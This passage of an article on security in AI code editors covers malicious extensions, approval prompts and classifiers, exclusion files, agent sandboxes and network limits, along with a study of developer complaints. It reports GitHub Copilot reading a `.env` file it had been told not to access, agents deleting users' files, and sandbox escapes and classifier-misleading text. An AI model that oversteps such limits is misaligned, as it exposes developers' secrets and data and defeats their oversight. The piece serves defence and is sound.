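Accounts differ on which companies fixed the recommendations. RedGem (2026), which republished a report by The Hacker News, lists Cursor and Google. The website TechLife reports that Google removed 13 recommendations on 26 December 2025 and that Windsurf had not responded. Cybersecurity Help includes Windsurf among the companies that had made a fix. With two accounts against one and no statement from Windsurf, its users can't safely assume that it had fixed the problem by then. The Eclipse Foundation also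 removed contributors who were not the official publishers and tightened its checks, which protects users regardless of what their editor recommends.

The mistake resembles the ones Marzouk found in old editor features. Recommending an extension by name was reasonable in VS Code, where the expected publisher owned the name. The forks kept the feature but switched to a different marketplace, where the same name could belong to anyone.

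#### Malware on both marketplaces

Open VSX had a more serious problem in October 2025, when Koi reported malware called GlassWorm in several extensions. GlassWorm hid code in characters that an editor does not display, so the code looked like empty space to anyone reading the file. It stole developers' credentials, including some that could let an attacker publish more malicious extensions.

That month, the Eclipse Foundation, which operates Open VSX, announced new safeguards in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). It would automatically scan extensions at publication for malicious code and exposed secrets, and share threat information with other marketplaces. It also reminded publishers to manage their access tokens carefully, since anyone with a publisher's token may be able to release an update in that publisher's name.

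Microsoft's marketplace has had malicious extensions too, so the forks' dependence on Open VSX explains only part of the risk. In January 2026, someone published an extension there that claimed to be an assistant from Moltbot, a popular open-source AI agent that had no VS Code extension. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026), the extension ran each time the developer started the editor and installed a genuine remote-desktop program that the attacker had set up to connect to their own server. Microsoft has since removed the extension from the marketplace.

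The remote-desktop program could make such an attack harder to recognise, because many companies use it legitimately and a scan that looks only for known malware may not flag it. Open VSX's scan at publication could not catch the altered copies of Claude Code, because they never passed through Open VSX. To catch them, Cursor would have had to keep checking the files in its own cache, or the editor would have had to check each file as it arrived.

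## Which protections cover which parts

A check on every file in Cursor's marketplace would have stopped the altered copy of Claude Code, but it would not stop a planted instruction or an attack on an outdated browser engine. The other protections are just as limited, because each acts at one point in the editor.

The table compares protections in Cursor and VS Code as of late 2026, but leaves out Workspace Trust. The agent's built-in tools are the functions that read, search and edit files without using the shell.

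| Protection | Agent's built-in tools | Terminal commands | Browser engine | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts and allowlists | Some actions | Those that no rule or sandbox lets through | Only the agent's use of it | No |
| Exclusion files | Partly | In Cursor, only inside the sandbox | No | No |
| Agent sandbox | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Through separate settings | Inside the sandbox | Through separate settings | No |
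| Fewer agent tools | Yes | Yes, if the agent has no shell | Only the agent's use of it | No |
| Extension allowlist | No | No | No | At installation |
| Faster engine updates | No | No | Known flaws | No |
| Separate machine | If the agent runs there | Yes | Usually not | Those installed there |

### Approval prompts and command allowlists

A command allowlist specifies which actions the agent can take without an approval prompt. Neither the prompts nor the allowlist applies to what an extension does.

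New sessions in VS Code use a level called Manual permissions unless an organisation has chosen another. Despite the name, common commands that only read data run automatically, according to Microsoft, while risky ones, such as those that delete files, need approval. The developer can approve a command once, for the session or permanently, and can extend the approval to every command that begins the same way, such as `npm run build`. Approving `npm run build` approves whatever the project's files define it to do. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because VS Code has to assess a command from its text.

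Cursor asks for approval less often. Its security page still listed approval of terminal commands as the default in September 2026, but Cursor's *Run Modes* lists a mode called Auto-review as the recommended default since version 3.6, released on 29 May. In this mode, allowlisted actions run immediately, other shell commands run in the agent's sandbox if possible, and a classifier, a small language model on Cursor's servers, checks the rest. The classifier can read files on the developer's machine, such as a script the agent is trying to run. If it blocks an action, the agent can try another approach or ask the developer.

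VS Code offers a similar optional check called Assisted permissions. Both companies warn that the model can make mistakes, and neither gives an error rate. An attacker's text could also mislead the classifier, since it may read the same files as the agent.

The main drawback of approvals is that they use up the developer's attention. Writing for Cursor, Haugland (2026) reports in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that people stop inspecting prompts carefully as they accumulate, especially when running several agents at once. This is a company's observation, not a measurement, but Anthropic and Microsoft describe the same habit.

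### Files that exclude data from the agent

A developer can list files that the agent should not read, such as a project's `.env` file. In Cursor, this list is a file called `.cursorignore`. Writing the list takes little effort, but every part of the editor that can read files has to enforce it.

The list of excluded files can fail in the terminal, because a shell command can read any file that the developer's account can read, whatever the editor's settings. Cursor's agent sandbox prevents this by making the excluded files inaccessible to the commands inside it. In *Documentation feedback*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user welcomed this behaviour but complained that the official documentation still described the terminal as outside the list's control. The list covers a terminal command only if that command runs in the sandbox, so companies need to know whether it does before they rely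 on the list.

In *Impossible to hide secret*, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested a complaint that a GitHub Copilot user had posted on Reddit. They told Copilot not to access a `.env` file, then asked it to fix a database connection problem. After two follow-up prompts, Copilot read the file and tried to change it, with no attacker involved. The rule failed in the kind of task where it mattered most, because an agent that can't connect to a database has an obvious reason to look for the password. This was a single reproduction, so it doesn't show how often Copilot ignores such rules.

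#### Suggestions based on recently viewed code

Secrets can also reach a model without the agent opening a file. AI code editors offer next-edit suggestions, which predict the developer's next change and insert it when they press Tab. To make the prediction, the editor collects context in the background, including code the developer recently viewed.

*Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang et al., 2026) describes how a developer briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key in plain text elsewhere in the project. Adding the file to `.cursorignore` did not help, because the exclusion applied to the editor's project index, while recently viewed code reached the model by another route. The editor's developers confirmed the cause.

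The group then tested Zeta, the openly available model behind Zed's suggestions. They wrote ten cases in which a recently viewed configuration file held a secret and the file being edited did not, and ran each case ten times. The model suggested the secret in 70% of the runs. In another test, the simulated developer typed a password and immediately undid the change. The model suggested the deleted password every time, because the editor's edit history still contained it.

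These rates measure how often a model repeats a secret it has seen, in cases the researchers designed to provoke the problem. The runs did not test how often `.cursorignore` fails. The leaked key ends up in the project's source code rather than going straight to an attacker, but the developer may then publish it without noticing.

Agent sandboxes and approval prompts don't cover these suggestions, because no command runs and the developer accepts the text by pressing Tab. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers. Of the developers, 81.1% had noticed security problems in suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly checked whether suggested code was secure. Keeping real passwords out of the project folder and using separate ones for testing would protect a developer even when the exclusion fails.

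### Agent sandboxes

An agent sandbox limits what a command can do after it starts, so the sandbox can work even if the model has followed a planted instruction. On a Mac, Cursor writes a set of rules for each command, using a system feature that Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses. On Linux, it uses two kernel features. On Windows, Cursor runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, because Windows' own sandboxing features are better suited to browsers than to developer tools.

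By default, sandboxed commands in Cursor can read and write files in the workspace. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists files that these commands can never change, including the `.vscode` folder, the file for multi-folder projects and Git's configuration. Several of Marzouk's attacks changed files on this list, which is possible through the agent's editing tool because the sandbox doesn't cover it. The folders for rules and skills stay writable, so a hijacked command could still alter the guidance that later sessions receive. A project can also carry its own sandbox settings, which take priority over the developer's personal ones, so they are worth checking before using an agent on an unfamiliar project.

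Cursor limits reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read files across the disk, including the developer's SSH keys. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a stricter setting that requires the agent to get approval before reading outside the workspace and blocks sandboxed commands from accessing most of the disk. The setting is off unless developers or their company turn it on.

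VS Code's agent sandbox is still in preview, and is experimental on Windows. It covers shell commands and every program they start, and can also cover MCP servers. Zed's sandbox is on by default, but commands can still read most of the disk, according to Zed's documentation.

#### How sandboxes change the number of prompts

Sandboxing limits the harm a command can do, so vendors let sandboxed commands run without asking for approval. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in permission prompts in the company's own use of Claude Code.

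The two figures don't fairly compare the products, because Claude Code prompted users about most operations to begin with and Anthropic's staff may not work like Cursor's customers. Haugland also doesn't say whether the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents were doing similar tasks. Both figures measure convenience rather than attacks prevented. Fewer prompts might lead developers to read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither company tested this.

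A strict sandbox also causes many ordinary build and test commands to fail because it denies access they need. In *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025), a Cursor user complains that the agent "struggles and fails simple commands". Haugland's team found that agents often retried a blocked command without asking for more access, and reduced the problem by telling the agent which restriction had caused the failure. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported systems ran with the sandbox.

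A developer frustrated by a command that fails in the sandbox may add it to the allowlist. Cursor's documentation from May 2026 says that allowlisted commands skip the sandbox, so this removes the sandbox's limits on the command, even though it looks like only permission to run it. Allowing access to just the folder or website that the command needs would be safer.

Sandboxes can have flaws. The security firm Wiz found that a flaw in six coding assistants let a malicious project trick the agent into editing files outside its sandbox, and some vendors have fixed it, according to OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants*. In July 2026, Pillar Security found the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity incomplete, and Google did not patch the flaws in Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding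 agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

### Why extensions and the renderer stay outside

The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to a process and all its descendants. An agent sandbox begins with a shell command. The editor's main process starts the renderer and the extension host separately, so neither inherits those limits.

Moving the extension host into the same sandbox would break many extensions. A looser sandbox is possible, but all the extensions in a window share one process, so the operating system can't set different limits for each. The sandbox would have to allow everything the most demanding extension needs, and a malicious colour theme would get the same access. Useful limits would require separate processes as well as separate permissions.

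Chromium's sandbox already covers the renderer and is stricter than the agent's sandbox. In Forever Security's tests, a more privileged process fetched files for the local pages, and limits on shell commands would not have affected that process.

Sandboxing also doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools. According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools, MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. VS Code uses its permission system to control the tools that read and edit files. A mistake in those permission checks could let the agent read or edit files that the operating system would have blocked a sandboxed command from accessing.

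### Limits on outgoing connections

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent that can read SSH keys and contact any server can send the keys to an attacker. An agent with no network access but full control of the disk could change other programs and use them to escape the sandbox.

By default, Cursor lets sandboxed commands connect only to a list of dozens of sites that developers commonly need, including GitHub, Google's cloud services and the npm registry. This keeps most installations working, but anyone, including an attacker, can store data on some of these services. The rules match only domain names or IP addresses, so they can't allow one GitHub project and block another. A company with stricter needs can replace Cursor's list with its own.

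This limit matters particularly in Cursor because commands can read much of the disk by default. VS Code allows outgoing connections even when its sandbox is on, so developers have to restrict them separately. The default policy in GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* lets an agent install components and push code to GitHub. GitHub suggests tighter rules if a project doesn't need the network or shouldn't use the developer's credentials.

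Network restrictions also cause more failures and prompts. Cursor blocks private network addresses by default, which can break a test that needs a database on the office network. The list of permitted sites doesn't determine when Cursor asks for approval. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, Cursor explained to a user that a command could trigger a prompt even if it contacted only permitted sites.

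Rules for sandboxed commands do not apply to the editor's own connections. They would not have stopped Cursor from downloading the JSON schemas in Marzouk's attack, or the altered extension from contacting its server. A company firewall could cover every part of the editor, but it could not easily distinguish a developer's ordinary upload to GitHub from an upload of stolen data.

### Narrower agent tools

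A hijacked agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. A developer who wants an explanation of unfamiliar code could give the agent tools for reading and searching but not the shell or the browser. Without the shell, the agent couldn't have run the commands planted in Liu and colleagues' tests. It also couldn't run the project's test suite, so this restriction suits some tasks better than others.

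VS Code lets users turn off many tools, though not all of the built-in ones. Turning off a tool protects better than requiring approval, because a tired or misled developer might approve a harmful use. Cursor has separate protections that require approval before the agent uses the browser, deletes files or changes files outside the workspace.

A tool's credentials matter as much as the tool. VS Code's security guide warns that access to a permitted service may include the ability to change or deploy things as well as read them. An agent that fetches tickets needs an account that can read them, but if that account can also delete projects, anyone who hijacks the agent can delete them too.

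### Extension allowlists and engine updates

An extension allowlist lets a company decide which extensions its developers can install. It would have blocked the fake Solidity extension, which relied on a developer choosing the wrong search result. Each new extension needs a review, which delays the developer who wants it.

The list would have helped much less against the altered copy of Claude Code, which used Anthropic's real identifier. Restricting the list to reviewed versions might also have failed, since someone can change the files without changing the version number. The editor would have had to compare the files with the ones the company reviewed. VS Code's request that users trust an extension's publisher before it runs the extension has the same limit.

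Faster engine updates protect the renderer against flaws that Chromium's developers have already fixed. OX Security showed this directly with a page that crashed an old version of VS Code but not the current one. Updates require developers to restart the editor and its maker to spend time on testing. Promises to update also need checking. Cursor had expected to ship its engine fixes by the end of October 2025. But the user who complained on the forum about its sandbox was running version 2.0.43, which was built on 30 October and still contained Electron 34.5.8 and Chromium 132, so Cursor very probably missed its target.

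### A separate machine

Developers can run the agent on a separate computer, either a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a remote server. Unlike an agent sandbox, this can cover extensions. Docker's *Connect VS Code to a sandbox* describes a setup in which the project's files, terminals and extensions are in an isolated environment and only the editor's window remains on the developer's machine. A malicious extension in that environment can't read the SSH keys on the developer's machine.

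The renderer stays on the laptop in this arrangement, so a flaw in the browser engine still puts the laptop at risk. Moving the renderer as well would require running the whole editor on the other machine and viewing it remotely.

Running the agent in a virtual machine limits the damage from an attack because most of the developer's data is outside the machine. But an agent repairing a web shop's checkout page needs the shop's code inside the machine, and may need a database password to run the tests. An attacker who controls the agent can read both, and can send them out if the machine has internet access.

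Some products limit what an attacker can steal. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the developer's Git credentials outside the agent's machine. A separate service checks each request, for example that the agent is pushing code only to the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential. An attacker could still submit bad code during the session but couldn't steal the credential for later use. Docker similarly keeps Cursor's login details on the host when Cursor's agent runs in a Docker sandbox.

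Sharing folders with a sandbox or container weakens its isolation. The sandbox described in Docker's *Default security posture* blocks web traffic unless a rule allows it, but still shares the developer's project folder. The protection from a dev container, which is a container set up for a particular project, also depends on which folders and permissions the developer gives it. A worktree only separates copies of the code and doesn't restrict the agent.

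Tools often isolate the agent instead of asking the user to approve its actions. Cursor's cloud agents run on their own machines and never ask before acting, and its agent also runs without approval prompts by default in Docker's sandbox. This is reasonable for actions that only affect the isolated environment, but riskier if the agent has an account on another service, because deleting the machine won't undo a deployment or a message already sent.

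Virtual machines and cloud sessions have the biggest drawbacks of these protections. Cursor's engineers rejected virtual machines for sandboxing individual commands on Macs because the virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Unsaved editor state, uncommitted changes and extension tools don't transfer automatically to VS Code's cloud sessions. For developers who often open strangers' projects, these drawbacks are probably worth accepting, particularly if they use the machine for only one project and then delete it.

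### What developers say they do

In their main study, Akhond and colleagues looked at which problems developers report and which remedies they recommend. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts from January 2023 to March 2026 and used a language model to find possible complaints about the security or privacy of AI coding tools. Two researchers read the 3,801 candidates and kept 446. They sorted the complaints into 32 issues in 10 categories, five for security and five for privacy.

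Unauthorised file operations were the largest security category, at 43.1% of the 297 security posts. Most of those posts concerned deleted files or folders. Uncertainty about what the tools collect and keep was the largest privacy category, at 45.9% of 194 posts. Prompt injection appeared in only 2.7% of the security posts.

The researchers also found 1,318 comments with practical advice, which they grouped into 13 remedies. Some comments recommended several.

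| Remedy | Comments |
|---|---|
| Restrict the editor's settings and permissions | 345 |
| Check the generated code by hand | 239 |
| Use version control | 232 |
| Protect sensitive files | 143 |
| Use a sandbox or other isolated environment | 105 |
| Run a model locally | 94 |
| Follow the employer's rules | 74 |
| Ask the vendor, or change version | 74 |
| Read the documentation | 65 |
| Keep the agent's memory of projects separate | 56 |
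| Turn off telemetry (usage reporting) | 38 |
| Monitor tools and extensions | 24 |
| Keep logs | 20 |

The advice in the comments matches the complaints. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of a project, is excellent for restoring deleted files, but it can't undo the theft of a key. Only 8% of the comments recommended isolation and fewer than 2% mentioned monitoring extensions, although an extension can do more harm than most planted instructions.

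These counts reflect what people notice and choose to discuss. A developer will notice a missing folder right away but may never learn that an extension copied a password, so the low figure for prompt injection doesn't show that such attacks are rare. Cursor received the most complaints, 130, partly because people discuss it more than most of its rivals. The researchers confirmed only a few of the reports themselves and caution that their counts are not vulnerability rates.

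The search may also have missed many posts. The researchers found no relevant posts among 200 random ones that the model had rejected, and concluded that few were missing. But a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of 1.5%, or about 16,000 of 1.1 million posts. The real number is probably much smaller. Even so, the 446 posts are better evidence of the kinds of problem developers encounter than of how common each one is.
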